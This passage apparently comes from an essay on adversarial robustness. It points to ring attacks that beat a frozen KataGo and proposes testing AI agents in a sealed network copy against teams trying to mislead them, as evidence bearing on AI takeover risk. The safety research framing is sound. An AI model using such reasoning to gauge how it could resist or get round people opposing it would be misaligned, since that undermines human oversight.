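The Go programs alone aren't enough to settle this, because most of the later ones differ from the 2022 network both in strength and in having trained against attackers. A cleaner comparison would be to train a new attacker, with the same budget each time, against successive versions of one program that had never been exposed to a ring attack.

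The important experiment for agents would test them against people trying to mislead them. Researchers could give a capable agent long tasks in a sealed copy of a real network and vary how much the opposing team knows about the agent. If the agent completed most tasks without interference but almost none against a modestly funded team, its fragility would limit what it could do against people who resist it. Critics would then have a good reason to worry less about a takeover, though not the reason they usually give. That reason would no longer hold if the agent recovered from being misled and avoided the same trick the next time, which the frozen KataGo could not do.
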